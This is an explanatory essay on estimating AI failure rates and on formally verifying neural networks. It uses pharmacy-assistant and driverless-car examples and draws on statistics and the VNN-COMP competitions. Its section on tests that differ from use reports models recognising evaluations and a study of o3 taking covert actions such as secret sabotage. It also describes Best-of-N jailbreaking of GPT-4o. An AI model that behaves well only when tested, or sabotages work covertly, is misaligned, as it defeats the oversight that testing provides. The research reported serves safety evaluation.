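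Programmers have long measured code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests have run. This is almost useless for a neural network, because the network runs nearly the same code on every input and its parameters determine how its outputs differ. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) proposed neuron coverage as a replacement in *DeepXplore*. A network is made of many small units, called neurons, that each turn their inputs into a number. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose number has exceeded a chosen threshold in at least one test.

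DeepXplore searched for inputs that would activate new neurons and make several networks trained for the same task disagree. Disagreement revealed probable errors without anyone having to label the right answer. In one example, a slightly darkened road image made one driving network steer towards a guard rail while the others steered away. The method found thousands of errors in 15 networks, but that result doesn't separate the contribution of neuron coverage from that of the search for disagreement.

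*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) found no strong correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of natural inputs in it that the network got wrong. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reported that tests generated to raise neuron coverage found fewer defects, looked less natural and pushed the networks towards a narrower range of answers.

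These results are not very surprising, because a neuron can be equally active when the network is right and when it is wrong, and an error may depend on how thousands of neurons act together. Some researchers have responded with more elaborate measures. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2023) uses the joint distribution of activity in each layer and reports a better match with the diversity of the tests and the errors they found.

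The most useful finding so far for language models comes from *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025), which found that jailbreaks and ordinary questions activate noticeably different sets of neurons. A detector based on this difference classified about 94% of prompts correctly. A developer could use a similar measure of neuron activation to choose test prompts unlike the ones already tried. But a model with high neuron coverage may still have many failure modes, and no one has established how to convert coverage into a failure rate.

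### Estimating what the tests have not yet found

Statisticians have a better way to estimate how much is missing, and it needs only a record of how many times each failure mode has appeared. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Alan Turing developed it while working on the Enigma code during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose the pharmacy draws 10,000 conversations at random from real use, runs them as tests and sorts the failures into modes. Some modes appear dozens of times, but 12 appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next conversation will reveal a new mode is

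(number of modes seen exactly once) / (number of runs) = 12/10,000 = 0.12%.

To see why, we can set aside one of the 10,000 conversations at random and look at the other 9,999. The chance that the one set aside shows a new mode is 12 in 10,000, because exactly 12 conversations have a mode that appears in no other. The next conversation should have almost the same chance of showing a new mode. *Estimating the Missing Mass, Partition Function or Evidence* (2026) points out that the estimate needs no assumption about how the probabilities are distributed, so it also works for heavy tails.

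This number is useful to anyone who repairs failures as they appear. If the pharmacy perfectly fixed every mode it had seen, with no side effects, the assistant would still fail in about 1 of every 830 conversations. At 40,000 conversations an hour, that is about 48 failures an hour, all from unseen modes. The estimate would also distinguish Koopman's two cars. In a billion miles without any fixes, about 990 modes would appear exactly once in the car with 100,000 equally rare modes, and almost certainly none would appear exactly once in the car with 100.

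The estimate is reliable only if the tests are run without any fixes. If a developer fixes each failure mode as soon as it appears, no mode can appear twice, so every mode counts as seen once and the estimate comes out too high. It is better to collect a batch of failures before repairing any of them. The estimate also depends on how staff sort the failures, since merging two rare modes into one category makes the system look more thoroughly explored. With only 12 modes seen once, the true figure could easily be half the estimate or nearly double.

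*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought the method into software testing. It compares a tester to an ecologist who traps insects in a rainforest and wants to know how many species the traps have missed. The "species" might be bugs, or the different paths that inputs take through a program. The tester is a fuzzer, a program that generates huge numbers of inputs in search of crashes and security holes. Böhme ran the popular fuzzer AFL on six open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months and found that the estimates had fairly low bias and became more accurate as testing went on. This was encouraging because AFL does not draw its inputs independently; it tends to generate variations on inputs that have already reached new paths.

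Counting paths also gives some information when no failure has occurred. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the chance of discovering any new species is then an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error, since an error would itself be a new species. But the bound applies to the inputs the fuzzer generates, and users may send quite different ones.

Newer work applies the same idea to trained models. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) uses it to estimate the chance that a generative model's next output will be one it has not produced before. The estimate closely tracked the true value on two artificial distributions where that value was known. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea from conditions that a machine-learning system has never encountered to those it has encountered too few times to support a claim about its reliability. This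 kind of estimate seems a better measure of coverage than the share of scenarios tested, because it weights each gap by how often users would encounter it.

### The rule of three

If the pharmacy's 10,000 conversations contained no failures, the number of failure modes seen once would be zero, and so would the estimate, which is too optimistic. The pharmacy needs to know the highest failure rate that is still compatible with seeing no failures in 10,000 conversations.

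If the assistant fails with probability *p* in each conversation, independently, the chance of *n* conversations without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three. After 10,000 clean conversations, the pharmacy can claim with 95% confidence that the assistant fails in fewer than about one in 3,300 conversations. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. A confidence of 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, 10,000 clean conversations would occur less than 5% of the time, not that there is a 95% chance the assistant is safe enough.

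| Claim to support with 95% confidence | Failure-free use needed |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 dangerous dose per million conversations | 3 million conversations |
| Fewer than 77 injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| Fewer than 1 failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

The two rates for driving come from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock, published by the research organisation RAND. They took the rates at which Americans were injured and killed on the roads in 2013 and calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no worse. For deaths, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a single one, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. One death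 would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, rather than just show that it is below a limit, the same fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years and involve 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before releasing the cars to the public.

Fleets have since grown, and at Waymo's autumn 2025 pace of two million miles a week, 275 million miles takes about two years and eight months. But those miles come from a service already carrying passengers, so they can't be evidence for the decision to start it. The software also changes many times in that period.

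The rule also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If the pharmacy's checker catches only half of the dangerous doses, *n* conversations with no detected failures give a bound of 6/*n*. In general, a checker that catches a share *s* of failures gives a bound of 3/(*sn*). Using a language model to grade another model's answers can therefore weaken the claim considerably if the grader misses failures, even if it never raises a false alarm.

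Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reject this approach for software. They argue that a program's chance of failure is seldom the same on every run, because programs keep information from one run to the next. They describe a program with a counter that overflows on run 65,536. After 65,535 runs without a failure, the rule of three would support a failure rate below about 1 in 22,000, but the next run would be certain to fail. They add that running a million copies for an hour each does not show what one copy will do in its second hour.

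This is a good objection to careless use of the rule. It applies directly to language models because their replies depend on the conversation so far. Testing 10,000 conversations of one question each gives no evidence about the fiftieth turn of a long one. The pharmacy can partly meet the objection by treating a whole conversation of realistic length as one run. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini reply to critics of this kind that the probability should also include doubts about assumptions. Dropping the numbers would leave those doubts in place and make them harder to see.

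### Very low failure rates

Authorities often require that critical aircraft systems fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a given system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli worked out what it would take to measure such rates. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, its mean time to failure is 10 billion hours, or about 1.1 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

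They then asked whether a developer could reach the target faster by finding and fixing faults and extrapolating the trend. An earlier experiment had recorded the failure rate of a small program as its programmers removed one fault after another. The rate fell from 98% of inputs to 11%, then 0.26%, and after three more fixes to 0.08%. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after about 17 fixes. But the last fault would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 22 billion test inputs. Even if the program handled only one input a minute in use and tests ran a thousand times faster, the search would take 42 years. For five other programs, it would take between 19 and 66 years. For programs that handle 10,000 or more inputs an hour, it would take tens or hundreds of thousands of years.

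A third possibility is to combine several imperfect systems. Suppose separate teams write three versions of a program, each of which fails once in a million runs, and the majority decides the output. The combination fails when two versions fail together. If they fail independently, this happens in about 3 × (1/1,000,000)² of runs, or 3 in a trillion. At one run per second, that is about one failure in 93 million hours, and testers would only need to measure the three individual failure rates, which is feasible. But if the versions tend to fail on the same inputs, the combined failure rate could be several hundred thousand times higher. To rule this out, testers would have to measure how often two versions fail together, which is as rare as the failure they were trying to avoid measuring.

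Experiments have not supported the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Daniels and Tudor describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which such programs failed together substantially more often than chance would predict. A later analysis of the same data estimated that a majority vote of three versions would be five to nine times more reliable than a single version. That is a worthwhile gain, but far less than the improvement of about 330,000 times that independence would give in the example above. The same problem arises when a developer multiplies the miss rates of two guardrails trained on similar data.

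Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route, in which a probability expresses how strongly someone believes a claim and evidence changes it. If an observer starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate and then sees it run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time *t* is

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. To have an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, it must first run for a billion hours without failure. Other evidence helps less than people expect. If a development method has produced a good enough system in all *n* of its previous uses, the same reasoning gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next system will also be good enough, which is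 92% after ten successes in ten uses.

Later writers often quoted Littlewood and Strigini as saying that the lowest failure rate anyone could demonstrate was fixed at one in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. In 2011 they denied it. They had shown only that each kind of evidence has a limit, which depends on the system and the budget. Faster computers had already moved the limit by making it easier to simulate enormous numbers of tests. The main doubt was now whether the simulator and the program that judged the results were correct, rather than whether there were enough tests.

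### Using what the developer already knows

Most assessors have some opinion about a system's failure rate before they test it. For example, engineers may have separately verified a car's simple emergency-stop system, or a model may be the successor to a reliable one. Ordinary Bayesian methods can use this knowledge, but they require the assessor to state a probability for every possible failure rate. When the data contain few or no failures, arbitrary choices in those probabilities can determine the result.

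Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. The assessor states only a few beliefs that they can defend, and the method gives the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, studied a simple case in which an expert makes a claim about a failure probability and admits to some doubt. If an expert is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, the worst case is that the system fails every time when the expert is wrong. The chance of failure on the next use could then be as high as 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 1%, nearly all of it due to the expert's doubt.

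Test results reduce the doubt. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's problem. Let *θ* be the assessor's confidence, before any road tests, that the car's death rate per mile is no higher than an ambitious goal *ε*. The claim to support is that the rate is at most *p*, which is higher than *ε*. In the worst case the rate is exactly *ε* if the assessor is right, and just above *p* if not. After *n* miles without a death, confidence in the claim is then at least

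*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

Suppose a self-driving car is meant to be 100 times safer than human drivers, but the claim to be shown is only that it is as safe as they are. An assessor who starts 90% confident that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death to become 95% confident in the claim, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. An assessor who starts 10% confident needs 476 million miles.

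The method saves test miles only if the 90% confidence is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on evidence such as the record of similar systems and the verification of simple safety subsystems, which is plausible for an emergency brake but much less so for the overall behaviour of a language model. Even unlimited failure-free driving cannot support a claim stronger than the original goal, because the assessor has expressed no belief about lower rates. Failures can also greatly increase the mileage needed. If 43 deaths occur, the method needs 79 billion miles to support a rate 20% below that of human drivers, compared with 5 billion by Kalra and Paddock's method, because the deaths count heavily against the belief that the cars had reached their goal.

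### What a patch does to earlier test results

All of these bounds describe only the tested version. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) sets out the strict rule that tests support a reliability claim only for the same version of the software. Daniels and Tudor allow an exception if the developer can justify why a change doesn't invalidate the earlier data, but otherwise the test count restarts at zero.

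If miles count as evidence only for the software version that drove them, frequent patching limits how much safety a system can demonstrate. Suppose a fleet drives two million miles a week and receives new software every week. Each version accumulates at most two million miles, so even with no deaths, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one death in about 670,000 miles, nearly 140 times the rate for human drivers. Twenty years of driving without a death would not lower the bound for the current version.

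Most people would feel that twenty clean years should count for something. Zhao and colleagues worked out how much. Suppose version A has driven the 69 million miles it needed, and the developer then releases version B. The assessor's confidence that B is no worse than A determines how many more miles B must drive without a death to support the same claim:

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles needed |
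|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

With a doubt of 1%, version B needs more than a quarter of the miles in the original test. With a doubt of 20%, it needs far more miles than version A did, so the developer could apparently do better by ignoring version A. This happens because the assessor had 90% confidence in A's design from other evidence, but has only the comparison with A to go on for B. If that other evidence applies equally to B, the assessor should use it again.

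Under this method, earlier testing can also count for less than expected when only the surroundings change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues considered a car that moves from winter to summer driving, with 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replaced only about 120 summer ones, and adding more winter driving had less and less effect. They left software updates to future work.

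What a developer needs, then, is a strong argument that a particular patch has made nothing worse, and the kind of patch makes a great difference here. Suppose the pharmacy has 3 million clean conversations on record and adds a pattern rule that replaces certain replies with advice to ask a pharmacist. It can run the rule over all 3 million logged replies and see exactly which ones would change. If there are 600, staff can read them. A reply that tells someone to see a pharmacist can't contain a dangerous dose, so for this failure the old evidence carries over almost completely. (It would not carry over for a different requirement, such as never turning away someone who needs urgent help.)

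The same reasoning gives a general bound. The new version can fail where the old one did not only if the two behave differently, so

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of conversations in which the replies differ.

Measuring that share only requires comparing two texts, not judging whether a reply is safe. But further training changes the wording of nearly every reply, so the share is close to one and the bound is useless. After such a patch, the pharmacy has to run its tests again. Retesting is easier for a language model than for a car, since a computer can replay the opening questions of a million old conversations overnight. Later turns are harder to replay, because what a parent asked next depended on the old version's reply.

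Developers can also limit exposure while the new evidence builds up. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which the developer releases a vehicle in stages and, at each stage, calculates a conservative probability that it will operate without failure for a limited period. The first stage is small, so a bad version can do less damage, and each stage without a failure helps to justify a larger one.

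### Repeated sampling and rare outputs

A language model's rare failures may be occasional failures on a common question or consistent failures on a rare one. A tester who can sample a million replies must choose how many different questions to ask and how many replies to sample for each. Suppose 1 question in 10,000 always produces a dangerous dose. If the tester samples 1,000 replies to each of 1,000 questions, there is a 90% chance that none of the questions is dangerous and all million replies are clean. A million different questions with one reply each would include about 100 dangerous ones. For the first test, the rule of three holds only if *n* is the number of questions, 1,000.

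Repeated sampling is the right choice when someone may keep asking until the model complies. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues submitted each harmful request up to 10,000 times, with random changes to its spelling and capitalization. GPT-4o eventually complied with 89% of the requests. Testing each request only once would have produced a much lower rate.

For any one request, the chance that the model has still not complied falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over many requests, it falls much more slowly, as a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains that this happens because some requests have an extremely small chance of success on each attempt. The *k*/*t* law for large programs arises in the same way.

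Forecasting methods try to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic start with the probability that each test question will produce a given bad output. For a specific piece of text, they can calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word fragment, so they can measure a one-in-a-billion chance without sampling a billion replies. They found that if *p* is the highest probability among *n* questions, −ln(−ln *p*) rises roughly in a straight line as ln *n* increases, as extreme value theory would predict. They fit the line to results from a small test and extend it to the number of questions expected in use.

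With invented numbers, suppose −ln *p* halves each time the number of questions grows tenfold.

| Number of questions | Highest chance of the bad output on any one question |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 180 |
| 1 million | 1 in 13 |

A test with 1,000 questions would almost certainly show no bad output, even if the tester sampled thousands of replies to each. Based on the forecast, a service that receives a million questions should still expect one that gets a dangerous reply about 7% of the time it is asked. Jones and colleagues successfully forecast behaviours such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals, for up to a thousand times as many questions as they had tested.

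The line is an extrapolation, so it can miss a separate kind of question that has a much higher probability of failure but isn't in the test. It also requires the test questions to come from the same distribution as the real ones. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) takes a different approach. One of its methods deliberately generates inputs that are more likely to produce the rare output, then corrects the estimate to account for this. The method beat plain sampling, but the tests used small models, outputs of a single word fragment, and inputs from exactly specified distributions, which a pharmacy doesn't have for its customers' questions.

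### When tests do not resemble use

The rule of three, the Good-Turing estimate and the forecasts all depend on the tests being a fair sample of real use. Littlewood and Strigini warned that the same program can be reliable for one customer and unreliable for another, and that nobody knew how to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another. If the tests differ from real use only in the proportions of each kind of input, a developer can correct for this by measuring the failure rate for each kind separately and weighting it by that kind's share of real use, but this doesn't work for kinds of input that the tests left out.

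A language model, unlike most conventional programs, may pick up signs that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the strongest models, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Both did better on transcripts of a model carrying out a task with tools than on ordinary chats.

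A model's ability to recognise a test when asked does not prove that it acts on that recognition. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2025), provides better evidence. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take "covert actions", such as secretly sabotaging a task or withholding relevant information from the user. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also wrote more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Covert actions became less common when the researchers altered the reasoning to strengthen such thoughts, and more common when they removed them. Some of the thirtyfold improvement may therefore exist only in tests, and the experiment can't show exactly how much.

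When developers patch a model by training, this is worse than an ordinary mismatch between tests and use, because the training examples tend to resemble the tests. Measured failures can fall because the model has learned the intended behaviour, or because it has learned to recognise tests and behave as intended only during them, and a retest with similar prompts won't show which. Tests taken from real conversations, with the same tools and untidy details, contain fewer signs that they are tests.

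A model's ability to recognise tests can greatly weaken a failure bound. Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of its *n* tests and never fails in those. Only the remaining (1 − *r*)*n* tests are evidence about its behaviour in use, so the rule of three becomes 3/((1 − *r*)*n*). If the pharmacy's assistant recognised 90% of 3 million test conversations, a perfect record would support a bound of one dangerous dose in 100,000 conversations instead of one in a million. A developer who doesn't know *r* can't calculate the bound.

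## What formal verification can prove

A test can mislead because the model behaves differently when tested, or because nobody tried an input that causes a failure. A formal proof avoids both problems by showing mathematically that a system meets a requirement on every input in a stated set, including those never tested.

A proof of safety needs a mathematical model of the system, a specification, and a derivation showing, in steps a computer can check, that the model meets the specification. If the mathematical model leaves out something important, or the specification is wrong, the real system can be dangerous even if the derivation has no errors.

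Neural networks look like good candidates for proof because the developer has every parameter and can write the whole network as a formula. The specification usually gives a range for each input and a range that the output must stay within.

### Interval bounds

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂)

*y* = *h*₂ − *h*₁.

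Many networks use the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose that *x*₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *x*₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, and that safety requires *y* to stay above 0.1.

The simplest method of proof, interval bound propagation, works through the network one layer at a time, calculating a lower and upper bound for each value. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ is at least 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and at most 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so *h*₁ lies in [0.1, 0.5]. Similarly, *h*₂ lies in [0.5, 0.9]. The output is therefore at least 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and at most 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. These few calculations bound the output for infinitely many inputs, but the bound is too loose to prove that *y* stays above 0.1.

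The requirement does hold. Both sums are always positive, so ReLU changes nothing, and *y* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2*x*₂, which lies between 0.2 and 0.6. The interval method failed to prove this because it treats *h*₁ and *h*₂ as if they could vary separately. An output of 0 would need *x*₁ to be 0.4 in one unit and 0.6 in the other. In a network with many layers, this overestimate of the range grows from layer to layer, so a failed proof is often no evidence that the network is unsafe.

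### Branch and bound

One remedy is to split the input range and bound each piece separately. If we split *x*₁ at 0.5, each half gives *y* in [0.1, 0.7], which narrowly fails the requirement that *y* be above 0.1. If we split each half again, all four quarters give lower bounds of 0.15, which completes the proof.

Branch and bound automates this. The tool discards each piece it has proved and splits the others again, until it has proved the whole range or found an input that breaks the requirement. It has to choose its splits well. For example, halving *x*₂ instead of *x*₁ would have left the lower bound at 0 in one of the halves.

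Splitting the input ranges works when a network has only a few inputs. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, and halving the range of each one would make 2 to the power 150,528 pieces. For networks with this many inputs, tools usually split on the hidden units instead. They consider separately the case where a unit's input is positive and ReLU leaves it unchanged, and the case where it is negative and the unit outputs zero. The tools also carry formulas through the network rather than plain intervals, which would have given *y* = 2*x*₂ immediately in the example. The best tools in the latest annual competition combined these two ideas on graphics processors, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

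### Why no method is always fast

If bounds don't settle whether *n* of the hidden units are active or inactive, there can be 2ⁿ cases to check. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but every known method that always finds one or rules one out takes exponential time in the worst case.

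Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In a puzzle of the type called 3-SAT, the solver has to make every clause in a list true at once, where a clause might be "*a* or *b* or not *c*". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, one ReLU unit can compute that clause:

1 − ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*).

The result is 0 if *c* is true and both *a* and *b* are false, and 1 otherwise. The network adds the results for all the clauses, and a few more units rule out inputs between 0 and 1. The puzzle has a solution if and only if the sum can reach the number of clauses. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and computer scientists have sought a method that does so for more than fifty years without success.

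This result concerns the worst case. Many useful networks are much easier to verify, and a developer can train a network so that its bounds stay tight.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

The classic success is the verification of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. A prototype used 45 small neural networks, each with 300 hidden units and five inputs that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. Each network scores five pieces of advice, such as a turn to the left or no turn at all, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. Katz and colleagues checked, for example, that a network never advises that there is no conflict when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The networks were ten times as large as any that earlier methods could analyse.

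The original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, the organisers allowed 116 seconds for each of the 186 questions about these networks.

Having physical quantities as inputs helped a great deal. An engineer can write "straight ahead and approaching" as ranges of distance, angle and speed. If the network had worked from a camera image, nobody could have written down which combinations of pixel values show an approaching aircraft.

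The proofs also cover only one piece of advice at a time. Proving that two aircraft stay apart would require a mathematical model of how they move after each turn, how soon the advice changes and how accurate the sensors are.

### The 2026 competition

Thirteen verification tools competed in VNN-COMP 2026. Its main track had 3,373 questions, each consisting of a network, a requirement and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 (94%), proving 1,982 requirements and finding counterexamples to 1,182. But the makers of the tools vote on which groups of questions count in the main track, and a deliberately simple baseline that one of the organisers entered settled 46%. The table shows the range of networks.

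| Network | Parameters | What the tools had to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Medical sentence classifier | 4,000 | Rewordings of a sentence stay in the right class |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice is acceptable over ranges of distance, angle and speed |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives a tiny change to every pixel |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | The label survives small changes to between one pixel and all of them |

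VGGNet16, an image classifier from 2014, was the largest network. The winning tool scored 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points over 24 equally weighted groups, so it must have settled some questions in every group, including VGGNet16's. But a counterexample earns as many points as a proof, so the total doesn't show how much the tool proved about that network.

The transformers are more relevant to language models, which have the same basic design. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the transformers' makers cut them down to two or three layers because full-sized ones were too hard to verify. They label only about 60% of small photographs correctly. Even a small language model, with a billion parameters, is more than 10,000 times as large.

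Provable networks also tend to be less accurate. One group of questions used six networks that a researcher had trained to be provable. Four were trained on small photographs in ten classes and two on photographs in 200 classes. One of the ten-class networks labelled 84% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66% would keep their correct label if every pixel value changed by up to 2/255 of the full scale. Another ten-class network, trained to withstand changes of 8/255, labelled only 57% correctly, with proofs for 35%. Across all six networks, the tool ran out of time on 5% of the images, after nearly 17 minutes on each.

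### Mistakes by the verifiers

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. In the 2026 competition, at least eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The tool with the most such answers, 955, had a last-minute bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. Two researchers made the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months by having Anthropic's Claude models write the code.

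When tools disagree about whether a requirement holds, the organisers require the one that claims a violation to produce a counterexample, an input that causes the violation. They catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or the question belongs to a group that they built with known answers.

Many proofs also treat the network's numbers as exact, but computers round them, so the network that runs can differ slightly from the one in the proof. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a requirement on one computer but satisfied it on another.

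Researchers have developed ways for a verifier to write out its derivation so that a much smaller program can check it. Ladner and colleagues describe a long-term goal of requiring such derivations from all tools. Until then, users of most verifiers have to trust the whole tool.

### What a proof could say about a language model

The first difficulty is finding a true claim to prove. A language model normally gives every possible continuation a probability above zero. Unless the developer cuts off the unlikely ones, the pharmacy's assistant can produce a dangerous dose, so no verifier could prove that it never will. A claim that the probability stays below some limit might be true, but it would have to hold for every conversation a parent could type.

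A small classifier that screens the parents' questions, like the medical classifier in the competition, is a more realistic target. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The researchers who proposed the task generated rewordings of each sentence and drew the smallest box that contained all the rewordings' points. The tools then had 20 seconds per box to prove that the classifier assigns every point in it to the right class.

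The pharmacy could prove in this way that its filter catches every point in a box around "What dose for a two-year-old?" But the box is built from a particular set of rewordings, and a parent may phrase the question in a way that falls outside it, just as a new wording could get past the engineer's first rule. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that turns the sentences into numbers.

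### Randomized smoothing

A different kind of certificate works for a classifier of any size because the method uses only the classifier's outputs. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) make many copies of an image, add random noise to every pixel value in each copy, classify the copies and return the most common label. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation *σ*, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

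Let *p* be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label. Now suppose that someone alters the original image by a distance *d*, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all its values. The cloud of noisy copies moves by *d*, but most of it still overlaps with the old cloud. Even in the worst case, the label's probability is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/*σ*),

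where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The label keeps its majority as long as this is more than one half, which is true for every *d* smaller than

*R* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*).

With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 2.326 and *R* is about 1.16. No change smaller than that can alter the answer, whether it comes from dirt on the lens or from an attacker. (If the developer also has an upper bound *q* on the probability of the second most common label, the radius becomes *σ*/2 × (Φ⁻¹(*p*) − Φ⁻¹(*q*)), which can be larger.)

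The formula is a theorem, but the developer has to estimate *p* from samples, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that *p* is at least 0.997, and the radius is 1.37. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius rises only to about 2.0. The rule is more reliable here than in ordinary testing because the developer generates the noise, so the samples are independent and come from the right distribution.

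The certificate covers only small changes to an image. Spread evenly over a photograph with 150,528 values, a distance of 1.16 changes each value by 0.003, which is less than one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A sticker that covers 1% of the picture and shifts the values there by half that range produces a distance of about 19. The certificate also applies to one image at a time, and it shows only that the label is stable, so a wrong label can be certified too. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could certify a correct label within a distance of 0.5 for 49% of the images. In 2019 no other certification method worked at that scale.

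### The "Guaranteed Safe AI" proposal

Stable labels do not ensure that people are safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes proofs about how an AI system affects its surroundings. The developer would need a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions change the world, and a specification of which changes are acceptable. A verifier would then produce a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of harm, that anyone could check. The paper argues that developers should be responsible for supplying such a guarantee above some threshold of risk or capability, since critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards.

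A driverless shuttle that has to stay in its lane makes a small example. Let *x* be its distance in metres from the centre of the lane. The specification is that *x* always stays between −1 and 1. The world model is that in each second the steering network moves the shuttle sideways by *u*(*x*), and the wind moves it by a further *w*, which is never more than 0.1 in either direction:

next *x* = *x* + *u*(*x*) + *w*.

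The verifier uses interval bounds and branch and bound to show that *x* + *u*(*x*) lies between −0.9 and 0.9 for every *x* between −1 and 1. The wind can move the shuttle by at most 0.1, so a shuttle that is inside the band now will still be inside it a second later. The same argument applies to every later second. One finite check of the network therefore covers an unlimited number of journeys, which test driving could not do.

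### Objections to the proposal

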